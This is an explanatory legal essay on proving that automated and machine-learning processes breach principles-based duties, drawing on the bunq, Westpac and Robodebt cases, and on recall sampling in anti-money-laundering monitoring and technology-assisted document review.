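# Proving that an AI-driven process falls short of a principles-based legal duty

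## Principles-based duties, burdens of proof and learned systems

Principles-based regulation governs firms through broadly worded duties instead of detailed instructions. A principles-based duty, which courts also call an open standard, states the result or quality that the law requires, in words such as "adequate", "reasonable" or "fair", and leaves the method to the firm. A prescribed procedure, by contrast, is a step that people are expected to carry out under a rule, guidance or a regulator's habitual practice. For a bank, "know the purpose of the relationship" is a principles-based duty, and "ask every new customer the purpose of the account" is a prescribed procedure with the same aim.

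The difference matters most when a firm uses software to do the work. A bank that stops asking the question and infers the purpose from other information has plainly departed from the prescribed procedure, but whether it has broken the principles-based duty depends on whether it knows the purpose. Dutch judges have ruled on an almost identical case. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, wanted the online bank bunq to ask every new customer the question explicitly, according to the trade magazine Computable. In 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal sided with bunq on that point, but not on every other point, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*.

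### Why legislators leave the method open

Julia Black (2007), in *Principles based regulation*, a lecture on British financial supervision, compared a precise rule for stockbrokers with a principle. The rule obliges a firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day, and anyone can check compliance. But some customers would do better if the broker executed the order over a longer period, and a broker can avoid the deadline by bundling small orders into one too large for the rule to cover. The principle obliges the firm to treat customers fairly, which covers both cases. Black argued more generally that people want a rule to be easy to apply, certain and true to its purpose, but that any rule can have at most two of these qualities.

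The account question has the same weakness as the one-day deadline. A money launderer can answer "savings", a clerk can write it down, and the bank will have complied without learning anything. The question may also be a poor method for a bank that has no clerks. A legislator who states the rule's purpose instead does not have to foresee every technique that banks will invent.

Open standards leave firms less certain of what the law requires. In *Van herstel naar balans*, a 2022 report on money laundering, the supervisor DNB conceded that the Dutch anti-money-laundering act, the Wwft, contains many open standards and that firms sometimes find them hard to comply with. A gambling operator raised this problem in a case decided by the Kansspelautoriteit (2023), the Dutch gambling regulator. The operator argued that its precautions made it less exposed to laundering than its competitors, so it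 could let customers lose more before it investigated. It also objected that the regulator had never explained what counted as a high amount, and so could hardly accuse it of setting the amount too high.

But vagueness alone is a weak defence. In a ruling annotated by Affourtit (2017), the same appeals tribunal found the duty to have an "adequate policy" clear enough to enforce, and held that firms are primarily responsible for working out what it requires. Black distinguished certainty about what a duty means from predictability about how the regulator will react. Firms can accept some doubt over meaning if they trust the regulator to respect a reasonable interpretation. Critics see this latitude as letting firms do as they please, and Black (2008), in *Forms and paradoxes of principles-based regulation*, reported that they call the whole approach lax.

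Regulators usually fill the gap with guidance. Black described how the British financial regulator of the time used speeches, discussion papers, examples of good practice and the threat of enforcement to change how firms designed their products, without writing any new rules. Principles-based duties acquire prescribed procedures in this way. Although these procedures appear in no statute, a firm that departs from them can expect an enforcer (a regulator, prosecutor or private claimant who alleges a breach) to ask why.

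### Result, care and process

The type of duty then determines what the enforcer must prove. A duty to follow a process is the easiest to enforce. If the law required banks to ask every new customer the question, the enforcer would only have to prove that a bank had failed to ask one customer, even if the bank knew the answer anyway.

A firm meets a duty of reasonable care if it acts as a competent firm would have with the same information at the time. A bad outcome alone does not prove a breach. The enforcer needs evidence of what the firm knew, what else it could have done and at what cost. Under the British principles that Black discussed, breach always involved some element of fault, which the regulator had to show. DNB similarly conceded in its 2022 report that a well-considered judgment about risk can turn out wrong in hindsight without the bank's operations having failed.

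Under a duty of result, the enforcer compares what the firm achieved with what the law required. The firm's effort is no defence, though it may reduce the penalty. The difficulty is in defining the required result. The Wwft provision at the centre of the later dispute between DNB and bunq requires a bank to research its customers well enough to check continuously that each relationship and its transactions match what the bank knows of the customer and the customer's risk profile.

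Both sides read this as a duty of result. In *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), its decision on bunq's objection to a €2.6 million fine, the supervisor DNB wrote that it had deliberately not judged how bunq set up its monitoring, which combined hand-written rules with machine learning. It had looked only at whether the customer files showed the required result. bunq replied that its system had produced alerts in three of the four files at issue, that analysts had looked into transactions in all four, and that all four had led to reports to the authorities. DNB answered that the test was the quality of the checking, and it referred to sufficient depth and a sufficiently critical attitude, terms close to those of a duty of care. Even when both sides agree that a duty concerns results, the enforcer must therefore still establish how good the result had to be before it can show that the firm fell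 short.

### Who must prove the breach, and how surely

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the point. In a dispute over a breach, the enforcer normally bears it, and this protects new methods more than any other rule does. A firm that replaces a human procedure with software does not have to prove that the software is better, and the enforcer loses if nobody can tell whether the result was adequate.

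According to DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), the tribunal found some breaches proved and others insufficiently substantiated, and it set aside the part of DNB's order to bunq that rested on the second group. DNB later concluded that a regulator may still hold a bank's wrong assessments against it under an open standard, but that this requires even stronger reasoning than under a closed rule.

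The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. A private claimant in a civil court typically has to show that the breach is more likely than not. A Dutch regulator has to do somewhat more to impose a corrective order, which obliges a firm to end a breach. It must show that the breach is likely and, as a public body, must also investigate carefully and give reasons. The standard for a punitive fine is higher still, because the presumption of innocence applies to punishment. DNB accepted that it had to show beyond reasonable doubt that bunq had not achieved the required result. The same customer files could therefore be enough for a corrective order but not for a fine.

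Other countries have different rules on proof. In Australia, where the securities regulator sued the bank Westpac over rule-based loan-approval software, a court can impose a civil penalty on the balance of probabilities, although it must take the gravity of the allegation into account. Evidence that is insufficient in one country may therefore be enough in another.

The burden of proof can also shift to the firm on particular facts. The Wwft separately obliges banks to keep the documents and data they used to check customers. bunq argued that the lack of a note does not prove that no review took place. DNB replied that it may assume a bank has handed over everything relevant, so the bank bears the risk of gaps in the file. It relied on the 2017 ruling that Affourtit annotated, in which a firm that produced documents late had to prove its claim that they had existed at the time of the inspection.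 In bunq's case this remains the enforcer's view, since DNB was ruling on an objection to its own fine.

### From score to report

An automated system is any software that makes or prepares a decision, whether or not people wrote its rules by hand. Transaction monitoring, the work at issue in the bunq fine, includes both kinds of system. Banks process too many payments for staff to read, so software selects the ones worth reviewing.

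Older monitoring systems apply hand-written rules. The Dutch Banking Association's 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, gives the example of a rule that flags any cash deposit above €10,000. Such a rule is easy to explain, but it flags many honest shopkeepers and misses launderers who split their deposits.

A learned system takes its behaviour from data. Developers describe thousands of past customers by their features, such as weekly cash deposits or payments to high-risk countries, and label each one, often by whether the bank reported that customer. A training procedure then searches for the combination of features that best predicts the label. Nobody writes the resulting rule down, and analysts need extra tools to explain why one customer scored higher than another. The labels can also be wrong, because a launderer whom the bank never noticed appears in the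 data as an ordinary customer.

Once in use, the model gives each customer a score, say from 0 to 100. The bank chooses a threshold, and a score above it produces an alert, which the Dutch Banking Association's *Risk-based Industry Baselines Glossary* defines as a signal of a potentially unusual transaction or client behaviour. An analyst reviews the alert, perhaps asks the customer for documents, and either closes it or sends a report to the Financial Intelligence Unit, the government office that passes suspicious cases to investigators. A bank can also use the learned system one step later, to score the alerts raised by hand-written rules and close the low-scoring ones before any person sees them.

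People remain responsible for several of these steps, above all for choosing the threshold, which the model does not determine. When DNB judged bunq, it treated alert, review and report as one process. In its view, an analyst who considers all the information about a customer can still catch a payment that the software let through.

### Counting the errors

A monitor's errors are either false negatives, which are cases it should have flagged but did not, or false positives, which are cases it flagged but should not have. False negatives lower recall, the share of all relevant cases that the monitor flags, and false positives lower precision, the share of flagged cases that are relevant.

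Suppose a bank monitors 100,000 customers, of whom 200 are doing something it ought to report. These counts are invented to make the definitions clear. No real bank knows the second number, and estimating recall from a sample is a separate topic.

| Threshold | Alerts | Relevant customers flagged | False positives | False negatives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 500 | 120 | 380 | 80 | 60% | 24% |
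| 60 | 2,000 | 170 | 1,830 | 30 | 85% | 8.5% |
| 40 | 8,000 | 190 | 7,810 | 10 | 95% | 2.4% |

At a threshold of 80, the monitor finds 120 of the 200 relevant customers, so its recall is 120/200, or 60%. Of its 500 alerts, 120 are correct, so its precision is 120/500, or 24%. Lowering the threshold to 60 finds 50 more relevant customers but adds 1,500 alerts, or about 30 reviews for each extra customer found. Lowering it again to 40 finds only 20 more and adds 6,000 reviews, or 300 for each. A false positive may also require an honest customer to explain a payment. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a monitor that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.8% of these customers.

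Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Only a better model or better data can reduce both at once, which is what banks hope to gain from machine learning. An enforcer who thinks a bank misses too much can therefore accuse it of setting the threshold too high, or of using a monitor too weak to separate the customers at any threshold. Neither accusation follows from a recall figure alone. As the Dutch Banking Association points out, recall counts every missed case equally, although some matter far more than others.

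bunq used the trade-off in its defence. No monitor is watertight, it argued, and finding the balance between the two errors is the bank's job. DNB agreed that no monitor catches everything, but pointed to a high-risk customer, strikingly young for the pattern of payments on the account, for whom the software had raised no alert at all. It concluded that the process as a whole had failed, because analysts had not made up for what the software missed.

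According to the Dutch Banking Association, which represents the banks that want to make the switch, a new learned monitor will miss some customers whom the old rules would have led the bank to report. Overall detection may still improve if the monitor also finds customers the old rules missed. An enforcer who identifies a customer missed because of the switch has proved that the two methods differ, and perhaps that the new one failed in that case. Under a principles-based duty, the enforcer must also prove, to the standard the sanction demands, that the new method breaches the duty.

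## Evidence that a prescribed human procedure was dropped

An enforcer's simplest argument is that people used to carry out a step and the firm no longer has them do it. The facts are seldom disputed, because the customer file either contains an answer to the question or does not, and a firm that has automated the step will readily admit it.

The argument has had mixed results. DNB lost the main part of its case against bunq, and the Australian securities regulator lost its case against the bank Westpac. But the Australian government gave up its defence of Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, about a week before the hearing. Only bunq used artificial intelligence, while Westpac's software and Robodebt applied rules that people had written.

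### bunq's standard user profile

When someone opens a personal account, bunq assigns them a standard profile instead of asking what the account is for. According to Allen & Overy, the profile's limits include an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of at most €10,000. bunq drew up the profile by analysing its customer data, partly with artificial intelligence, and the vast majority of its customers stay within the limits.

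In effect, bunq had replaced a question to every customer on the first day with later questions to a few. According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, a law firm's account of the case, bunq keeps checking whether each customer still fits the profile, questions those who no longer do, and changes their profile where necessary. For example, the bank would question someone who opened an account to pay rent and buy groceries and then made 400 payments in a month.

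DNB examined bunq in November 2018 and on 18 July 2019 gave it an instruction, a corrective order that DNB may give only if it has established a breach. DNB alleged several breaches. The most contested were that bunq did not establish the purpose and intended nature of its customer relationships and did not monitor transactions adequately. DNB rejected bunq's objection in February 2020, according to its *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025). The Rotterdam court ruled a year later, both sides appealed, and the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal decided the case on 18 October 2022.

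Beyond the missing question, DNB's main argument was about timing. The Wwft requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of a relationship before it begins. DNB reasoned that a bank relying on an assumption, without specific information from the customer, learns what the account is for only by watching later payments, which is too late. This argument had some force, because the Act fixes when the bank must establish the purpose but not how.

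The tribunal rejected DNB's argument. In its view, bunq did reach a conclusion on the first day, namely a reasoned assumption that the new customer would behave like the great majority. The later checks served only to correct that assumption. The Act does not prescribe how a bank must find out the purpose, and the bank needs the information to assess the risk the customer poses. According to Computable, the tribunal found that DNB had not made a plausible case that the results of bunq's data analysis were inadequate for assessing that risk.

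When bunq updated its files on existing business customers, it worked out the purpose of the relationship from information it already held. DNB objected that the bank had not asked the customers. The tribunal found that the Act did not require banks to ask, and DNB could not explain why asking a company was the only way to learn which services it needed.

DNB's criticism of the transaction monitoring depended on its criticism of the profile. DNB argued that if every retail customer has the same profile, the bank cannot tell which payments are unusual for a particular person. The argument has some merit, since a student who suddenly received a hundred foreign payments a month could still be within the limits. But whether bunq missed such people was a question of fact that reasoning about the profile could not answer. Once the tribunal had accepted the way bunq gathered information about its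 customers, it rejected the monitoring allegation too. A related allegation under the prudential rules for banks also failed for lack of proof.

DNB did prove three other breaches, all of duties on which the Act is more specific. The Act requires a bank to investigate the source of funds where necessary, and bunq had not done this properly for some customers. It also requires a bank to establish who ultimately owns its business customers, which bunq had failed to do for some of them. The third breach concerned politically exposed persons, people whose prominent public positions make them a higher corruption risk. The Act requires suitable systems for recognising them, and bunq had also accepted them as customers without the proper permissions, a requirement that a bank cannot meet by assuming that most customers do not need permission.

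Press coverage made the ruling sound broader than it was. DutchNews' *Court slashes Bunq fine over money laundering checks* (2023) reported that the tribunal had found DNB wrong to ban the bank from screening customers with AI, and bunq (2022) said the tribunal had sided with it on using modern technology against money laundering. The tribunal accepted that the Act permits such methods, but it did not have to decide how many launderers the profile let through, because DNB had not shown that the profile was inadequate.

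The tribunal also limited what DNB could demand after proving a breach. The instruction had required bunq to have an outside party validate the repairs and to supply a statement from its management. The Rotterdam court struck down the validation requirement in 2021, and the tribunal ruled that neither demand was necessary to end the breaches DNB had proved. A bank can start investigating the source of funds without an outsider certifying that it has.

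DNB could still check for itself whether bunq had followed the instruction, and had already started doing so in July 2020. In June 2021 it concluded that the bank had made only partial progress. The ruling therefore left DNB to gather the evidence. An expert's validation may help a bank defend its system, but DNB could not use this order to make bunq commission one.

The loss also affected the two fines DNB had imposed on bunq in 2020. DNB reduced them in December 2022, and in August 2023 the Rotterdam court cut them further, by 85% according to DutchNews, because the bank's mistakes were much less serious than DNB had claimed. But the court confirmed that bunq had broken the law in several files. The €2.6 million fine of 2025 came from a new examination of individual customer files.

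### Westpac's spending benchmark

In 2017 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sued Westpac over home loans made between December 2011 and March 2015. Australia's consumer credit act requires a lender to assess, before lending, whether the loan would be unsuitable for the borrower. A loan is unsuitable if the borrower will probably be unable to repay it or could repay it only with substantial hardship, or if it does not meet the borrower's needs.

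The obvious way to check whether applicants can afford a loan is to ask what they spend and subtract it from their income. Westpac asked applicants for their expenses on a standard form with a list of categories. According to Bell Gully's *ASIC fails in responsible lending appeal*, an automated system of more than 200 hand-written rules then processed the answers. One rule identified applicants whose declared expenses exceeded 70% of their income. Another calculated whether the applicant could afford the repayments, but it used the Household Expenditure Measure, a statistical benchmark for household spending, instead of the declared expenses. The system could then give conditional approval.

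A hypothetical couple takes home $8,000 a month, declares expenses of $5,000 and applies for a loan that would cost $4,000 a month. Their declared expenses are 62.5% of their income, so the 70% rule does not apply. Using the $3,200 benchmark for their household, they would have $800 a month left over, but using their declared expenses, they would be $1,000 short. Simpkins (2020) reported in *ASIC concedes to Westpac responsible lending ruling* that ASIC called the benchmark frugal and argued that Westpac had approved loans to people whose real expenses were higher. The case covered up to 262,000 loans, according to Business News Australia's *ASIC appeals Westpac responsible home loan case*.

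ASIC alleged that Westpac had not carried out the assessment the Act requires, not that any particular borrower had received an unsuitable loan, which the Act separately prohibits. To win, ASIC had to show that an assessment counts only if the lender uses the applicant's own figures to decide whether the applicant can afford the loan. The parties had tried to avoid this question by agreeing in 2018 on a penalty of A$35 million. Justice Nye Perram of the Federal Court refused to approve it because they still disagreed about what the Act required, and therefore about how the bank had broken it.

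Perram dismissed the claim on 13 August 2019. The test under the Act is whether a borrower could repay without substantial hardship, and Perram thought present spending was weak evidence of that, because people cut back when they buy a home. The judge remarked that someone who eats Wagyu beef with fine shiraz every day can live on plainer food, and the press named the case after the remark. The relevant figure is the least the borrower could live on without hardship, which a list of current expenses does not show. Perram also found that Westpac had taken the declared figures into account through the 70% rule. A lender could choose how to assess a loan but could not make an unsuitable one.

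ASIC appealed, and in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020) the Federal Court of Australia upheld the result, with Justices Gleeson and Lee in the majority and Justice Middleton dissenting. *ASIC's appeal against the Wagyu and Shiraz responsible lending decision has failed* (Hilder and Standen, 2020) reports that the majority judges wrote separately but both held that the Act gave no basis for ASIC's prescriptive reading. The Act requires a lender to answer a question about the borrower but does not state which figures to use or how to weight them. Saville, Burgess and Phua, whose law firm acted for Westpac, concluded that lenders have latitude in deciding how to assess.

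Middleton read the duty to make inquiries together with the duty to assess. The Act requires a lender to make reasonable inquiries about the borrower's financial situation before it lends, and this would have little point if the lender could then leave the answers out of the calculation that mattered. On this reading, the lender has to take the borrower's own expenses seriously in the assessment itself, not only in a side rule. In *ASIC loses its responsible lending appeal to the Full Federal Court* (2020), Hunt & Hunt preferred Middleton's reasoning and noted that the judge wanted more comprehensive enquiries.

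The disagreement matters beyond lending because all the judges accepted that the Act required the lender to make an assessment. They differed over whether an "assessment" must use the particular facts that the lender was obliged to collect. ASIC's evidence about Westpac's software would have been the same on either view, and ASIC lost because two of the three judges read the duty more loosely.

All three appeal judges rejected a second claim, about loans on which the borrower pays only interest for the first few years. Westpac had calculated the repayments as if the borrower would pay off the principal over the whole term. Suppose someone borrows $500,000 for 30 years at 6%, with five years of interest only. Westpac's method gives repayments of about $2,998 a month, but the borrower will owe about $3,222 a month after the first five years, because the principal is repaid over the remaining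 25. The method therefore understates the later repayments by $224 a month, or 7% of the true figure. According to Bright Law's *ASIC loses Westpac responsible lending appeal*, the judges accepted it as a permissible way to assess the loan, so showing that it was less exact than another calculation was not enough to prove a breach.

ASIC had to pay the bank's costs and decided in July 2020 not to take the case to the High Court, Australia's highest court.

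### Robodebt's averaged incomes

In the Robodebt dispute, the government was the defendant. Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, had to establish that a person owed money before it could demand repayment. Benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law set their entitlement for each fortnight. Centrelink compared these reports with the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. This calculation did not use machine learning.

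An invented example with simplified rates shows what goes wrong. Suppose a student benefit pays up to $400 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar the student earns above $400. Two students each earn $26,000 in a year, and each claims the full benefit for the same 13 fortnights. Anna earns $1,000 every fortnight and conceals it. Ben earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims the benefit.

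| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income in the tax data | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $1,000 | $0 |
| Benefit received | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Benefit due | $1,300 | $5,200 |
| Real debt | $3,900 | $0 |
| Debt according to averaging | $3,900 | $3,900 |

Averaging gives the right answer for Anna but produces a false debt of $3,900 for Ben, who reported everything correctly. Both have the same annual figure, so no calculation based on it alone can distinguish them, because the tax data do not contain the fact that decides their cases under the law.

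Deanna Amato, a local government employee, brought the test case. Centrelink claimed that Amato owed $2,754 in overpaid benefits from the 2012 financial year. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Centrelink sent the letters to an old address, added a penalty when it received no answer, and seized Amato's tax refund before Amato knew of the debt. Lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid argued that officials had not genuinely evaluated the evidence they had, including the fortnightly earnings Amato had reported. The government could also have asked the employer for corroboration before claiming the money, but had not.

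The government conceded the central point in November 2019, and Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. The Canberra Times reported that the orders stated how Centrelink had spread the income over 26 fortnights and that no probative material supported the debt. No official could properly have been satisfied that Amato owed the amount claimed. The penalty and the seizure of the tax refund were also unlawful.

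Consent orders are weaker authority than a contested judgment, because nobody argued the other side. But the government had strong reasons to defend the scheme if it could, and the judge had to be willing to make the orders. The government had also already undertaken to stop raising any debt based only on averaging, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Two weeks before legal challenge Australian Government rewinds robo-debt* (2019). A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

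Robodebt was unlawful because dividing Amato's annual income by 26 did not prove that she owed a debt, and the same calculation by a clerk would have been no better evidence. An automated system that used payslips for each fortnight could have established a debt. Removing people from the process mattered because they could ask for those payslips, and the government stopped collecting that information when it stopped using them.

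### When a missing step proves a breach

Evidence that a firm dropped a procedure proves a breach if the statute itself requires that procedure, or if the new method cannot establish the fact that the statute requires. Otherwise it proves only that the firm changed its method.

Even where a statute requires a step, the enforcer has to read it closely. In ASIC's case against Westpac, the Act required an assessment, but Westpac's software had performed one. DNB did better with politically exposed persons because the required step was permission, which somebody either gave or did not give. The more general the statute's wording, the more ways a firm has to comply. A regulator may have told banks for years to ask each customer the purpose of the account, but guidance cannot make its preferred method the only lawful one.

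The other route does not depend on a required step, but the enforcer must show that the new method could not have established the fact, not just that it is less reliable. The example of Anna and Ben suggests looking for two people whose data are the same but whose legal position differs. If the old procedure would have told them apart and the new one cannot, the firm has lost its means of establishing a fact on which the legal duty depends.

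bunq's profile appears to fail this test at first. An honest customer and a launderer, both aged 30, look the same on the day they open their accounts. But the old question would not have separated them either, because the launderer would have lied. The comparison was therefore much less damaging to bunq than to Robodebt, where payslips would have settled the matter. The kind of fact also differed. Centrelink had to establish what a person had earned in a particular past fortnight. bunq had to form an expectation about the future, which it could revise as payments came in.

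Westpac's case lies between the two. Two families may have the same income and the same number of children, but one also pays for the care of a disabled parent. The benchmark treats them alike, but a list of their expenses might reveal the difference. A lender that looked only at the benchmark would miss this unless the expenses were high enough to trigger the 70% rule. This supports Middleton's view that the borrower's own figures belong in the assessment. Perram answered that the list does not show what the family could do without. That is true of a bare total, but less true of a list that separates medical costs from restaurants, and Westpac's form did divide expenses into categories.

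How each process handled errors also helps to explain why the results differed. bunq's assumption was provisional, and the bank asked customers questions when they stopped fitting it. In Robodebt, people had to disprove the government's assumption, and someone who had moved house might never learn of it. Centrelink treated silence as confirmation, although Centrelink had to establish the debt.

An enforcer can still use a dropped step as a lead. If a bank no longer asks about the purpose of an account, a supervisor knows which customer files to open first. The supervisor can also ask what the bank now relies on, and a bank that cannot answer is in a much weaker position than bunq was. Under a duty of reasonable care, departing from a procedure that every competitor follows may also be some evidence of carelessness, but it is weaker evidence if the firm changed its method deliberately and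 can explain why.

### How much freedom firms should have

The best argument for freedom of method is that the old procedure was often poor. Bird & Bird points out that what a bank learns from watching transactions is usually much more accurate than what a customer tells it in advance, and that banks can now ask new customers fewer questions. bunq called DNB's approach antiquated and ineffective. The bank and the law firm have a commercial interest in this view, but the weakness of the account question supports it.

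Declared expenses have a similar defect, because loan applicants have a reason to understate what they spend. When an applicant declares less than the benchmark, using the benchmark gives a stricter assessment. If the couple in the earlier example had declared expenses of $2,000 instead of $5,000, they would have had $2,000 a month to spare on their own figures but only $800 on the benchmark. A lender could guard against both understated expenses and expenses above the benchmark by using the higher of the two figures, but Westpac did not have to adopt the best available method.

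However, letting lenders choose their own method makes enforcement harder and leaves the public waiting longer, because a result is harder to check than a step. After its defeat, ASIC could still have pursued unsuitable loans, but it would have had to examine borrowers' finances and prove hardship in individual cases among up to 262,000 loans. The loans dated from 2011 to 2015, and the court case did not end until 2020, so some borrowers in difficulty would have waited nearly a decade for an answer even if ASIC had won.

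Robodebt shows that delay is harmful even when the legal argument is simple. Carney (2019), in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?*, wrote that legal experts had explained three years earlier why the scheme was wrong in law and in mathematics. Averaging continued in the meantime. If an enforcer must wait for evidence of bad results, a faulty system has time to produce them, and the people affected may be less able than a bank to go to court.

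These costs justify some prescribed steps, particularly where a mistake is hard to reverse or the people harmed may never find out about it, but not a general presumption that a firm breaches its duty whenever it drops the usual procedure. Such a presumption would have protected even the account question. It would also have put the burden of proof on every firm that tried something new, while leaving the old method untested.

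Legislators can decide which steps are worth keeping, and courts can help by showing them what the current wording allows. Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge who led Australia's royal commission into banking, argued that ASIC should go to court when it sees firms disregard the law, even if it expects to lose. According to the Australian Lawyers Alliance's *ASIC’s loss to Westpac is terrible for everyone* (2020), Hayne thought such cases would expose inadequate laws and encourage reform. The Westpac judgment showed fairly precisely what the Act was missing. ASIC would have won if the Act had required lenders to use applicants' declared expenses when calculating whether they could afford the loan.

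## Evidence from samples and error rates

An enforcer that must prove a poor result may face hundreds of thousands of cases, as ASIC would have with Westpac's loans. It can estimate the error rate for all of them by examining a few thousand chosen at random.

Supervisors often choose files that look risky instead of sampling at random. A targeted sample can prove breaches in the chosen files, but it can't show how common breaches are among all customers.

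### Estimating what a monitor misses

Suppose a bank's monitor flags 10,000 of its 1,000,000 customers. Analysts review every alert and find 1,000 customers the bank ought to report, so precision is 10%. Recall is harder to establish because it depends on how many of the 990,000 unreviewed customers the bank also ought to report.

To estimate that number, someone takes a random sample of 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged customers and reviews them as thoroughly as if the monitor had flagged them. Suppose six are relevant. The elusion rate, the share of unflagged customers who are relevant, is then 6/3,000, or 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor missed about 1,980 relevant customers. It found 1,000 of roughly 2,980 relevant customers, a recall of about 34%.

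The monitor's elusion rate of 0.2% sounds excellent, but its recall of 34% sounds poor. The elusion rate is low mainly because so few customers are relevant. If the bank had switched the monitor off, the rate would have risen only to about 0.3%.

Six is also a small count, and another sample of 3,000 might have contained four relevant customers, or nine. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of six runs from about 2.2 to 13.1 relevant customers per 3,000. If the true rate were 2.2 per 3,000, a sample would contain six or more only 2.5% of the time. If it were 13.1, a sample would contain six or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

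| Relevant customers per 3,000 unflagged | Elusion rate | Customers missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (lower end) | 0.07% | about 730 | 58% |
| 6 (the actual count) | 0.20% | about 1,980 | 34% |
| 13.1 (upper end) | 0.44% | about 4,300 | 19% |

A sample of unflagged customers that contained no relevant ones would not show that the monitor was adequate either. If 0.1% of the unflagged customers were relevant, a sample of 3,000 would still contain none 5% of the time. The bank could therefore say with 95% confidence only that it had missed at most about 990 relevant customers and that the monitor's recall was at least about 50%.

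The width of the range for recall depends mostly on how many relevant cases the analysts find. If they reviewed ten times as many customers and found 60, the range would narrow to between 28% and 40%. But that would mean reviewing 30,000 customers, three times as many as the monitor flagged. Courts sometimes order very large samples. In 2025, the court in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit over a chatbot's outputs, ordered a sample of 5 million prompts with their outputs.

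Small random samples are nearly useless for this purpose. A supervisor who opened 100 random files of unflagged customers at the example bank would have an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though the monitor misses two thirds of the relevant customers. Supervisors therefore have a good reason to look at risky files first.

### What the interval does to the standard of proof

Whether six missed customers prove a breach depends on what the enforcer says the law required. Suppose the bank had to find at least half of its relevant customers. A monitor that only just complied would miss 1,000 of them, and about 9% of random samples of 3,000 would then contain six or more. The best estimate is still that the bank fell well short, so a private claimant who has to show that a breach is more likely than not could win. A regulator who has to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt would probably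 lose, because of the 9% chance that a monitor that only just complied would do this badly.

If the law required a recall of 80%, a compliant monitor would miss at most 250 customers, and the chance of six or more of them appearing in the sample would be about one in 7,000. The six customers found would therefore leave very little doubt that the monitor breached an 80% requirement, although they leave a reasonable doubt about whether it breached a 50% requirement.

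These percentages measure how often a compliant bank would produce such a sample, not the probability that the bank is innocent, and a court must still weigh them alongside the other evidence. They also hold only if the enforcer drew one sample and reported it. An enforcer who drew five samples and showed the court only the worst would have a 37% chance of making the bank that only just complied look this bad. Both sides therefore have reason to agree on the method before sampling, and American litigators often do so.

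### Reasonable inquiry in document review

American courts have argued about these numbers for more than a decade in disputes over discovery, when each side in a civil case must hand over the documents the other requests (called "responsive" documents). Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to certify, after a "reasonable inquiry", that the response is complete, but it does not say how to inquire. This is a principles-based duty, and for a long time lawyers were expected to meet it by reading the documents.

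Technology-assisted review, or TAR, replaces much of that reading with software. Lawyers mark some documents as responsive or not, and the software learns from their choices and scores the rest. Nobody reads the documents with low scores. The other side sees only the documents it receives, so it cannot directly tell what the software left out.

In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015), a federal magistrate judge, treated it as settled that courts will let a party use technology-assisted review (TAR) if it wants to, and said they should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. The judge suggested that the requesting party could check the outcome by estimating recall at the end of the review, looking for gaps in the documents it received, and reviewing a sample of the rejected documents. Peck also quoted a 2014 US Tax Court opinion that declined to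 dictate how a party should review its documents, but allowed a party to return to court if it believed the response was incomplete and could support that belief. Under this approach, the challenger has to show the deficiency.

Rio Tinto and Vale agreed to draw a random sample from the documents that the software classed as non-responsive, and to disclose how many responsive ones they found and what recall this implied. They set no minimum recall. Their formula for the sample size, which assumes the hardest case of a half-responsive collection, was

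n = X² · N · P(1 − P) / (E² · (N − 1) + X² · P(1 − P))

where N is the number of documents, P the expected share that is responsive, E the margin of error and X the value 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence. With a margin of two percentage points, one million documents require a sample of 2,395. Ten million require only about five more.

That margin is adequate for common outcomes but too wide for rare ones. The bank's elusion rate was 0.2%, so a margin of two percentage points is ten times the rate. According to the law firm Sidley, the parties in Tremblay v. OpenAI disagreed in 2024 over whether to measure recall or elusion, and over the confidence level and margin. The plaintiffs proposed 98% confidence with a margin of two points, which requires reviewing about 3,380 documents on the usual formula. The defendants proposed 95% with a margin of five, which requires about 385.

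Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, set out a more demanding test for a price-fixing case. A producing party that used TAR had to draw 500 documents from those it had marked responsive, 500 from those a person had rejected and 2,000 from those the software had excluded unread. A lawyer who knew the case then reviewed all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had marked it. Blind review matters because a lawyer who knows the software rejected a document may be inclined to agree.

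In an invented case with a million documents, the calculation goes as follows.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 200,000 | 500 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Excluded by software | 700,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 21,000 |

The review found 90,000 of an estimated 115,000 responsive documents, a recall of 78%. Under Gilbert's order, a recall of 70% to 80% on this test was consistent with an adequate review, but a lower figure did not necessarily make a review inadequate, and a higher one did not necessarily make it adequate. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were new and important or repeated what the other side already had, so the producing party had to hand over the responsive documents it found in the sample, unless they were privileged. Parties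 whose lawyers read every document had to pass the same kind of test, with a sample of 2,500 documents drawn from those the lawyers had rejected.

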